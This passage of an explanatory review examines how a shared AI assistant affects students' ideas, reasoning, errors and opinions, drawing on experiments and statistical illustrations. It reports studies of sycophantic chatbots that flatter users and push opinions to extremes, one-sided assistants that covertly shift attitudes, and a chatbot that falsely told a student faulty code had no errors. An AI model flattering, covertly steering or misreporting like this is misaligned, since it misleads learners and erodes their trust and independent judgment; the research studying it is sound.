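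The gain in quality can be large enough to outweigh the loss of variety. Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas for products aimed at college students with ideas from students on a product design course. Potential customers then rated how likely they were to buy each product. The model's ideas were less varied, but they were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. A class that needs one good product might therefore do well with a shared assistant.

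If most students in a seminar bring the same reading of a novel, they have little to disagree about, even if each defends it well. The experiments here measure what people submit, and none observes a class discussion afterwards. A teacher could reduce the risk by having students write down their own reading before they open the assistant. Dong and Yakura cite earlier studies in which people who first thought on their own kept more original ideas than those who started with AI.

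## Reasoning and shared mistakes

When a question has one right answer, a teacher wants the whole class to agree on it. A shared assistant could still do harm if students all learn one method and never try the others, or if they all make the same mistake.

### Do models standardize how people reason?

In a March 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues argue that language models standardize reasoning as well as style. People reason in different ways. For example, Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Groups benefit from such differences. Because models reason within a narrow range, the review argues, the differences may disappear if everyone relies on the same few models.

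Most of the cited evidence on reasoning concerns the models themselves. When many people guess an unknown quantity, their errors partly cancel out, but models asked to simulate such a crowd gave nearly uniform, idealized answers. Developers favour step-by-step reasoning because it usually improves accuracy, but it can also slow learning. In a task where most vehicles followed a simple sorting rule and a few broke it, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o four times slower to learn the correct labels.

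There is much less evidence about people. The review cites experiments in which people's ideas became more alike, a finding that writers often accept suggestions that seem good enough, and recordings of weaker brain connectivity during AI-assisted writing. None of this shows which method people used to solve a problem, so the claim that uniform models make human reasoning uniform is an inference. The review also says that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the ablest individuals. Its source is a 2004 paper by Hong and Page, who used a mathematical model and simulated problem solvers to argue only that diverse groups can outperform the ablest.

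Researchers could test the claim by giving students problems with several valid solutions and counting how many methods a class uses with and without an assistant. The ratings of argument depth in rewritten essays don't test it, because two essays can contain equally long chains of reasoning with nothing in common.

### Code from a single lecture

Programming classes provide more direct evidence, since students hand in a complete solution. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues, 2026) studied an introductory Python course at a US university. Students had one 50-minute lecture to complete a number-guessing game and could use ChatGPT or any other model. Of 146 valid submissions, 119 were word-for-word copies of the AI's code. Nearly every student asked for a complete solution at least once, and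 only four asked for an explanation of the code.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the programs strongly converged, but their data can't show how much of this was due to AI. They had no comparison group without AI, and every student started from the same partly written program. They also sorted the programs into clusters and took the poor separation between clusters as a sign of similarity. But they had first rescaled every feature to have the same variance, which removes any information about how large the original differences were.

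Students who copied a complete solution from a single prompt scored higher on the day, with a median of 113 out of 130, compared with 103 for those who mostly wrote their own code. Final course grades didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

*Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (2026) analyses the size and characteristics of the code in 260 team projects, and how teams developed it, over ten semesters before and after ChatGPT's release. Comparing how similar the projects were within each semester could provide the baseline that Shao and colleagues lacked, if the teams had comparable tasks.

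### How many learners notice an error

In several experiments, researchers have planted mistakes in a chatbot to see how people respond. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes one by Tiffany Li and collaborators, who built an introductory statistics chatbot and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook and a search engine to check its answers, a button for reporting problems, and a small bonus for reporting them. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

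Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is little use to a beginner. Still, when a class shares an assistant, one student's report of an error could let the teacher correct everyone. If 30 students all meet the same error and each has an independent 15% chance of reporting it, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The chance would be much lower for errors that hardly any beginner can recognise.

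*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, 2025), a randomized trial of a maths tutor, reports a more hopeful result. Learners still improved when all of the tutor's feedback was wrong, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent more time thinking about the feedback. But users have little reason to check a tutor that is usually right, because they don't lose trust in it as they soon would in one that is always wrong.

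The largest of these experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven puzzles of this kind to 1,372 people across three experiments. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and a confident argument for the tempting wrong answer to others.

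In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%.

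The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that already tempts people, so some would have given it without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave also varied the chatbot's accuracy separately for each person and puzzle, so their participants didn't all receive the same mistakes, whereas students in a class might.

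### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

No study found so far measures how an assistant's errors spread through a real class. The numbers below are therefore only an illustration. Suppose that students working alone get 20% of questions wrong, in scattered ways. An assistant gets 5% wrong, and on every question 80% of the students adopt its answer while the rest work alone. The average error rate is then:

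0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

Students make less than half as many mistakes as before. But on the one question in twenty that the assistant gets wrong, the share of the class with a wrong answer is:

80% + 0.2 × 20% = 84%

On one question, about 25 students in a class of 30 are wrong, and 24 of them give the same wrong answer as the assistant. On each of the other nineteen questions, only about one student is wrong.

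This changes what students can learn from each other. If students worked alone, a group of four would almost always include somebody with the right answer. If they used the assistant, half of these groups would have nobody with the right answer to the question it gets wrong. In 64% of pairs, both students would have the assistant's wrong answer and could easily take their agreement as confirmation.

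Majority votes suffer too, but only in larger groups. The table gives the chance that a majority is wrong on a randomly chosen question.

| Number of voters | Working alone | Sharing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 31 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

When students make mistakes independently, adding voters soon makes a wrong majority very unlikely, but when they share an assistant, that risk can't fall much below the assistant's own error rate, however many students vote. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) gives a similar condition for numerical estimates, which is that a group becomes more accurate if its members' average error falls faster than the diversity of their judgments.

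The result depends heavily on the assistant making the same mistake for everybody. If it made mistakes at random in 5% of conversations, whatever the question, the average error would still be 8%, but the mistakes would be scattered and large majorities would almost always be right. Real assistants probably make both kinds of mistake. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers chose a task that GPT-3.5 would tend to get wrong. One student tried several times without getting a correct solution, until the chatbot replied that the faulty code had no errors. A whole class could get stuck on a problem like that.

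An error rate of 5% may also overestimate how often an AI tutor makes mistakes. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by the AI model LearnLM and found factual inaccuracies in only five. But tutoring messages are often questions and hints, which leave less room for error than full solutions.

### When students' errors aren't scattered to begin with

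When students working alone share mistakes, as they often do, an assistant can make their errors more independent. The closest test comes from medicine and used a program that reads scans, not a chatbot. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first, 336 trainees learned to recognise lung cancer and then judged 30 CT scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to get the program's help while learning, while judging, in both phases or in neither. The program was right about 25 of the 30 scans.

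He and his colleagues then calculated how accurate committees of three would be using majority vote, and how accurate they would have been if their members' errors were independent.

| Help from the program | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| While learning | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While judging | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
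| In both phases | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The gap between the last two columns is how much worse committees did because their members shared mistakes. Help while judging reduced the gap from 5.1 percentage points to 2.3. Help only while learning increased it to 6.4, although these committees still did better than those without any help.

Without help, the trainees often misjudged the same scans. When one trainee misjudged a scan, on average 57% of the others had misjudged it too, compared with an overall error rate of 32%. Most beginners probably misjudge certain scans, and the program could help with those. The trainees also rejected its wrong verdicts about two thirds of the time, far more often than Shaw and Nave's participants did. The trainees could see the scan, knew that the program made mistakes, and had a chance of a cash award for accuracy. A student who pastes in an assignment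 and copies the answer has much less to check it against.

In the second experiment, the benefit continued after trainees stopped receiving help. Those who had the program for the first 15 scans judged the other 15 without it, and shared mistakes lowered their committees' scores by 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 points for trainees who had never had help.

Groups can also protect their independence by having people answer first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of using AI across ten datasets. Decisions were more accurate when independent human judgments settled disagreements with the AI than when people received its answer as advice. The improvement came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. People who received advice were better at rejecting its wrong answers, so using independent judgments wouldn't necessarily stop a shared mistake.

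Outside education, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs that models' errors had spread to public forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than one would expect from people learning the facts. This is weak evidence that errors don't spread, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the later forecasts came from only about two months after the release. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than the models, whereas students usually consult an assistant because they know less than it does.

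### Misconception or copied answer?

Teachers use wrong answers to work out what students have misunderstood. If 24 of 30 students make the same mistake because they used the same assistant, the teacher may assume they share a misconception and spend a lesson correcting a belief that few of them hold. Shared mistakes don't prove copying either, as Maxwell found with his exam. An assistant's mistakes may even look like typical human ones. Spiro found that, across five subject areas, forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's release already followed much the same pattern as the models' errors, though five areas are too few to be sure.

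A follow-up question answered without the assistant would help the teacher tell whether a student has a misconception or copied the mistake. A student with a misconception will probably make the same kind of mistake again, while one who copied may answer correctly or make a different mistake. The teacher could also ask the assistant the original question a few times and see whether it gives the class's answer.

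Teachers can also misjudge a class on the questions that the assistant gets right. In the illustration, only 4% of the class gets those wrong, although 20% would if they worked alone. The other 16% need help, but their answers don't show it. Students may also leave fewer answers blank. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

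### Teachers and textbooks make mistakes too

A misprint in a textbook can reach every student in the class, and a teacher who misunderstands a topic may pass the error on year after year. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five mistakes of various kinds by tutors they saw as human and five by tutors they saw as AI. They mostly excused both. These numbers are too small to show which kind of tutor is more reliable, but students taught without an AI assistant also encounter mistakes.

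Sourati and colleagues reply that books and schools teach ways of reasoning that students must absorb and adapt, while a language model does the reasoning for them. If so, students might turn a textbook's error into several different mistakes, or notice it when they try to apply it, but they would copy an assistant's error unchanged. This is plausible, but they cite no direct comparison, and students can also copy a worked solution from a textbook without thinking.

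A clearer difference is that the teacher can read the textbook, whereas students' conversations with an assistant are usually private. Once somebody finds an error in the textbook, the teacher can warn this whole class and next year's, but an assistant's mistakes may change when the provider updates the model. However, an update can also remove an error for every student at once, and a student who doubts the textbook can ask the assistant about it.

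Researchers could compare textbooks, recorded lessons and assistants by randomly assigning classes to learn a topic from one of them, with the same few errors planted in each. They would count how many students in each class gave the planted answer rather than another wrong one, then test them again some weeks later without the source. They would correct the errors after this second test. They would also need to know how often each source errs in ordinary use, because an assistant that spreads each mistake to twice as many students would still mislead fewer students overall if it made a quarter as many mistakes.

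## Opinions and beliefs

Students who hand in similar essays about the death penalty may still disagree about it. To find out whether an assistant also changes what people think, researchers have to ask them after they finish writing. In the best-known experiments of this kind, the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided.

### Writing with a one-sided assistant

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without AI help. A second saw suggested phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers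 had set up to favour testing. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

People who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments don't explain the whole shift. People may come to believe what they have just written, or the assistant's points may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish these explanations. About 30% of people accepted none of the suggested text, and Dolan reports that their opinions moved too. If so, a school can't judge an assistant's influence by how much AI text an essay contains.

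In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had one-sided suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while those without suggestions didn't. Warning some people about the bias before they wrote, or telling others immediately afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. Few had noticed the bias themselves. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

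Warnings can work in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when people had first read that it was biased against their own party. According to the preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the strongest warning to Republicans mentioned that the head of OpenAI had donated $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden. People may find it easier to resist an open argument from an apparent opponent than a phrase that fits into their own sentence. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus among academic economists, so the warnings made people less likely to give up their misconceptions.

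The experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues extend an earlier one by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. In that experiment, 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant had praised social media said that it was, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The praising assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and a critical one moved them by 0.19 the other way. The views expressed in the posts moved by about 0.5, so judging people's beliefs from what they write with an assistant would exaggerate the change considerably.

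### A shift in the average isn't convergence

All these results concern averages, which can shift while the spread stays the same. Suppose five students hold opinions at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale, and their assistant's position is 4. The table shows three ways the class average could rise from 3 to 3.25.

| How the students move | New positions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
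| Each moves a quarter of the way to 4 | 1.75, 2.5, 3.25, 4, 4.75 | 3.25 | 1.06 |
| Each moves up by 0.25 | 1.25, 2.25, 3.25, 4.25, 5.25 | 3.25 | 1.41 |
| Only the students at 3 and 4 move | 1, 2, 3.75, 4.5, 5 | 3.25 | 1.52 |

Moving students' opinions towards the assistant's reduces their standard deviation by 25%. Shifting every student's opinion by the same amount, as in the "value drift" that worries ethicists in Estonia, leaves it unchanged. If the assistant persuades only students who are undecided or already half agree, the class becomes more divided. A survey scale that stops at 5 would record 5.25 as 5, so an equal shift would wrongly appear to reduce the spread by 5%.

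A study that compared only averages could make the opposite error with a neutral assistant. If the assistant's position is 3 and it pulls each student a quarter of the way there, the spread again falls by 25% but the average doesn't move, so the study would conclude that the assistant had no effect. This matters because people who relied heavily on AI in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues wrote far more neutral essays.

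The abstract of the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues and the press reports give only the average shift in attitudes, which is consistent with all three patterns in the table. The abstract's wording, that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position", sounds like the second row. Their second experiment could help distinguish the patterns because it recorded each person's earlier opinion. If the assistant pulled people towards its position, those who started furthest from it would move most. The researchers would have to compare them with people who wrote alone, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway.

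A rough calculation from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues gives no sign that opinions converged, but a question with three possible answers is too coarse to rule it out. Of the people who wrote alone, 33% said social media wasn't good for society, 35% said it was and the rest were undecided. An effect of 0.22 standard deviations implies that about 25% of those whose assistant praised social media said it wasn't good for society. If the three answers count as −1, 0 and 1, the standard deviation was about 0.82 without the assistant and 0.81 with it.

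### Which way ordinary assistants lean

Jakesch and colleagues found that 86% of the complete sentences their assistant suggested supported the intended side. GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a hidden instruction just before each writer's last sentence to bring the model back to its assigned view. A school's assistant would normally have no such instruction, so its influence depends on what it writes by default.

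*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for issue bias, using writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers gave the models 107 policy proposals, such as a tax on meat, in 77 kinds of writing task. Another model then classified each text as supporting the proposal, opposing it or neither, but the researchers hadn't yet completed a check by human coders.

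When the request was neutral, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided text in favour of 50 proposals and DeepSeek in favour of 38, while Claude, Gemini and Mistral fell in between. No model mostly opposed any proposal. The models usually took a side when asked to, arguing in favour 83% to 93% of the time and against at least 97% of the time. Students who already know what they want to argue would therefore usually get help arguing it.

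Some of the support seems to come from the wording of the proposals. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged about 0.8 in favour of each of two politically opposed proposals, introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Grok opposed the first and strongly supported the second. For the other five, a teacher's phrasing of an essay question may affect the answer as much as any political leaning in the model. Thirty students who paste in the same question could all receive text that leans the same way as the question.

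Other kinds of test find a clearer political leaning. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok's average of −8 didn't differ significantly from zero. In the Swedish study, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. A model that scores as liberal in role play may still write a balanced essay, and students ask for essays far more often than for role play.

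### Ordinary conversations and the spread of opinion

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured both the average and the spread of opinions after conversations with unmodified models. The experiment randomly assigned 4,088 people in the US to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy or chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of people said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views.

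On a scale from 0 to 10, people's opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, because people rarely give the same answer twice. But conversations about policy shifted opinions significantly more than conversations about travel.

The spread of opinions didn't shrink. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The increase was statistically significant on its own, but not when compared with the change among people who had discussed travel (p = 0.07), so the results don't establish that the models made people disagree more. Still, they give no sign of even a 5% pull towards a common position, which would have lowered the standard deviation by 0.15 if it started at about 3.

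Hewitt and colleagues compared these conversations with deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the same proposals in small groups. In the polls, the standard deviation fell by 0.13 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. That gap didn't narrow after the chatbot conversations. A good seminar discussion might therefore make a class's opinions more alike than private conversations with an assistant would. Few teachers would object to this if students had heard each other's reasons and found some convincing.

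After the conversations, average opinions moved in broadly the same direction as in the polls. The researchers found no significant differences between the six models' overall effects on opinions. On these questions, at least, choosing a single model seems unlikely to give a university's students distinctive views.

This study is the best evidence here on ordinary assistants, but each person had one conversation, and most students will have hundreds. It also measured people's opinions but not their reasons for them, so it couldn't detect the narrowing of topics that Bhat and colleagues saw even among writers who disagreed with their assistant.

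Conversations with AI can have lasting effects on people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. However, the researchers had told the model to persuade people of a chosen position, and Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts in their own study as modest compared with those that such instructions produce.

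### Assistants that agree with everybody

An assistant that sides with each student could preserve or increase the differences in a class. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a person who asks whether movies are getting longer will probably receive an encouraging answer, and so will a person who asks whether they are getting shorter. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. It is common in personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of what users had done 49% more often than other people did.

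*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The flattering chatbot made opinions more extreme mainly by presenting facts on only one side. People preferred it and considered it unbiased, but saw the one that challenged them as highly biased. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why opinions didn't converge in their own experiment, although they didn't test this.

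More extreme opinions increase the spread only if a class starts out on both sides of a question. If half the students are at 2 and half at 4, moving each of them one point outwards doubles the standard deviation. If they are spread evenly between 3.5 and 5, moving them all towards 5 makes them more alike. Flattery could therefore make a class more uniform if it mostly agrees already, even though it prevents uniformity in a divided class. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions and found that groups of similar people drifted towards extreme views on some questions, and that a neutral model pulled them back towards the middle. In mixed groups, a neutral model made little difference. Models that adapted to each person's profile had the largest effect. These results depend on how well the simulated people resemble real ones.

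An assistant also needs information about a student's views before it can agree with them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students from 11 US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models either a student's conversations or a short profile drawn from them, like those that assistants with a memory feature keep. With a profile, the models' personal advice became more sycophantic on the researchers' measure, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

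Students rated how well the models' political explanations reflected their views. The ratings rose by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the model could infer the student's politics from the conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini did so at least fairly accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Two classmates who share a licence and ask the same question may therefore get explanations with different slants. Schools that turn off memory to protect privacy may unintentionally make the answers more uniform. However, Jain and colleagues did not measure whether the students' own opinions changed.

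### When models learn from their users

Over several years, AI models and their users could influence each other. Developers train new models partly on people's writing and preferences, which older models may already have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could fix a whole population on the same beliefs, which may be false. They support the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations, but these three differ greatly in strength.

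In the mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from the AI, which forms its estimate from theirs. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its answer partly reflects what that person told it earlier. The same evidence is therefore counted again on every round, and everyone grows more confident without learning anything new. The group settles on a false value if:

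(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 300 students, weights of 0.06 each would be enough. But this assumes that the AI keeps learning from those students and that they never discount the beliefs it learned from them. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that checking facts counteracts the loop.

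In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. In all four debates, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work among copies of a language model that have no other source of information, whereas students also have parents, friends and newspapers.

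The observational evidence comes from 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version. When they followed the most active users and controlled for other differences, all six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

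These records cover the subjects people raised with a chatbot, which may change even if their beliefs don't. Someone who finds a new version better at programming might ask it fewer questions about religion. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

Laboratory work with real people supports one step of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Interacting with the AI made their own judgments more biased. However, people probably give up quick judgments about faces more easily than political convictions.

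### Following students over time

No study found so far has tracked the beliefs of a student cohort whose members shared an assistant. Jain and colleagues' two-week study of 38 students is the closest in setting, but the students attended different colleges and the researchers didn't track changes in their opinions.

A university could collect the missing evidence fairly cheaply by asking new students for their opinions on twenty contested questions and repeating the survey a year later. It would need to compare the change in the spread of opinions with the change at universities without a shared assistant, because students' opinions also change through their courses and friends. Asking students to give their main reason for each opinion, in their own words and without the assistant, would also show whether they still disagree but have begun to argue from the same few points.

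## Dependence, and what remains when the assistant is taken away

A student may hold an opinion firmly but need the assistant to give reasons for it. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on another source for one's beliefs, or for reasons one could not supply oneself. Everybody depends on other people in this way, usually sensibly, so a class's dependence on an assistant isn't necessarily a problem. Whether it is one depends on what the students rely on the assistant for and what they can still do without it.

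### When relying on others is reasonable

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the standard account. Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. In his formula, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe something, so B's reasons are about A. A patient who accepts a heart diagnosis may know that her doctor is well trained, but she has no evidence of her own about what is wrong.

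Hardwig argued that people who tried to think for themselves on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred to experts. He was rejecting the ideal that rational people think for themselves, which he illustrated with a maxim of Kant's. Experts defer to each other too. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

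By this standard, a history student can reasonably take an assistant's word for the boiling point of mercury. An essay on the causes of the French Revolution is different, because her course is meant to teach her to weigh those causes. She can usually follow the reasons in her own subject with some effort, whereas Hardwig's layperson may lack the training, or even the ability, to follow an expert's reasons.

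Hardwig accepts that laypeople can check an expert only by asking other experts, which leaves them depending on more experts. But he insists that every chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. Students can seldom tell where the chain behind an assistant's answer ends, since a language model learns both from people who investigated a question and from people who merely repeated an answer. A student who reads a reference the assistant gives can follow the chain at least one step further.

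Sharing one assistant makes its answers harder to check. Hardwig argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a second person accepts it on the first person's word. If thirty students believe something because the same assistant told them, their agreement carries no more weight than its answer alone. They are also less likely to discover that experts disagree on a question, and Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend judgment on such questions if possible. A class that reads only one textbook has the same problem.

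### Skill, sameness and willingness

After losing the assistant, students may perform worse than if they had never had it, produce work that is more alike, or be less willing to try. Any of these can happen without the others. Thirty students who all learn the same proof from an assistant become more alike, but also more skilled. Students who have let it write their essays all year may write badly without it, but in different ways. A student who can write well may still refuse to start without it.

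A university's usage records show which tasks people do with AI and what they produce, but not whether they become better at doing the tasks alone, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Experiments can measure that, but only in narrower groups. Fan concludes that existing data can't determine whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. She proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests taken without AI, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation.

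### Five days with ChatGPT, then none

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether students' ideas remain similar after they lose access to the assistant. They brought 61 students into a laboratory on seven consecutive days. Each day, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and unlimited time to work on a product problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. From day 2 to day 6, 31 randomly chosen students could use ChatGPT (GPT-4), while the other 30 worked alone. Nobody had it on days 1 and 7, or on day 30, when the students listed uses for a sponge.

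The table shows the results for the listing task. Novelty is the sum of the raters' scores for all of a student's ideas, so it also rises with the number of ideas. Similarity is the average cosine similarity of embeddings within each group.

| | Novelty, no ChatGPT | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, no ChatGPT | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (before) | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
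| Days 2–6 (average) | 21.9 | 39.7 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 (after) | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 (after) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Qinghan Liu and colleagues conclude that the students' creativity fell back to normal without ChatGPT while their ideas remained more alike. Most of the gain in creativity disappeared, but with about 30 students in each group, some of it could easily have lasted undetected. On day 7, the former users still scored 4.6 points higher on novelty, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Their product solutions were also significantly more useful (p = 0.021), although the text of the paper reports no significant differences that day. The paper gives conflicting results on whether novelty differed on day 30.

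The similarity result has received more attention because it suggests that an assistant can have a lasting effect on how a group thinks. The gap on day 30 was 0.06, a little under half the average gap while the students had ChatGPT, which means that the former users' ideas had about 9% less variance. Their ideas also shared more identical strings of characters. All 31 students had used the same model for several days, so their situation was closer to that of a class with a common licence than in most experiments.

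However, the day-30 result is based on ideas about a sponge that students produced in three minutes. The gap was only 0.03 on day 7, the day after the students lost ChatGPT, but had doubled by the follow-up about a month later. If the gap came from a fading habit, it would have shrunk, so the difference between the two days may have more to do with the objects than with ChatGPT. Liu's team also measured how widely the ideas spread on a two-dimensional map of embeddings. The former users' ideas were narrower than the other group's on day 30 but not on day 7. These maps distort distances, so they can't settle the question.

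The reported significance of the day-30 gap (p ≤ 0.001) is also doubtful, because the paper describes no correction for pairs that share a student. By a rough jackknife calculation, the gap would not be significant at the 5% level if students' average similarities to the rest of their group had a standard deviation of 0.06 or more. The paper doesn't report that standard deviation.

Even if the gap is real, the cause may not be specific to AI. The ChatGPT group had seen five days of example answers, while the other group had seen none. Students who spent a week reading the same printed list of ideas might also have thought of similar uses for a sponge. Contractor and Reyes found that Middlebury undergraduates who had used AI in a single session wrote essays a week later that were no more alike than other students' essays. That exposure was much shorter, so the two results are compatible. De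 Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of persistence in a few studies, but these remain tentative.

### Giving up sooner

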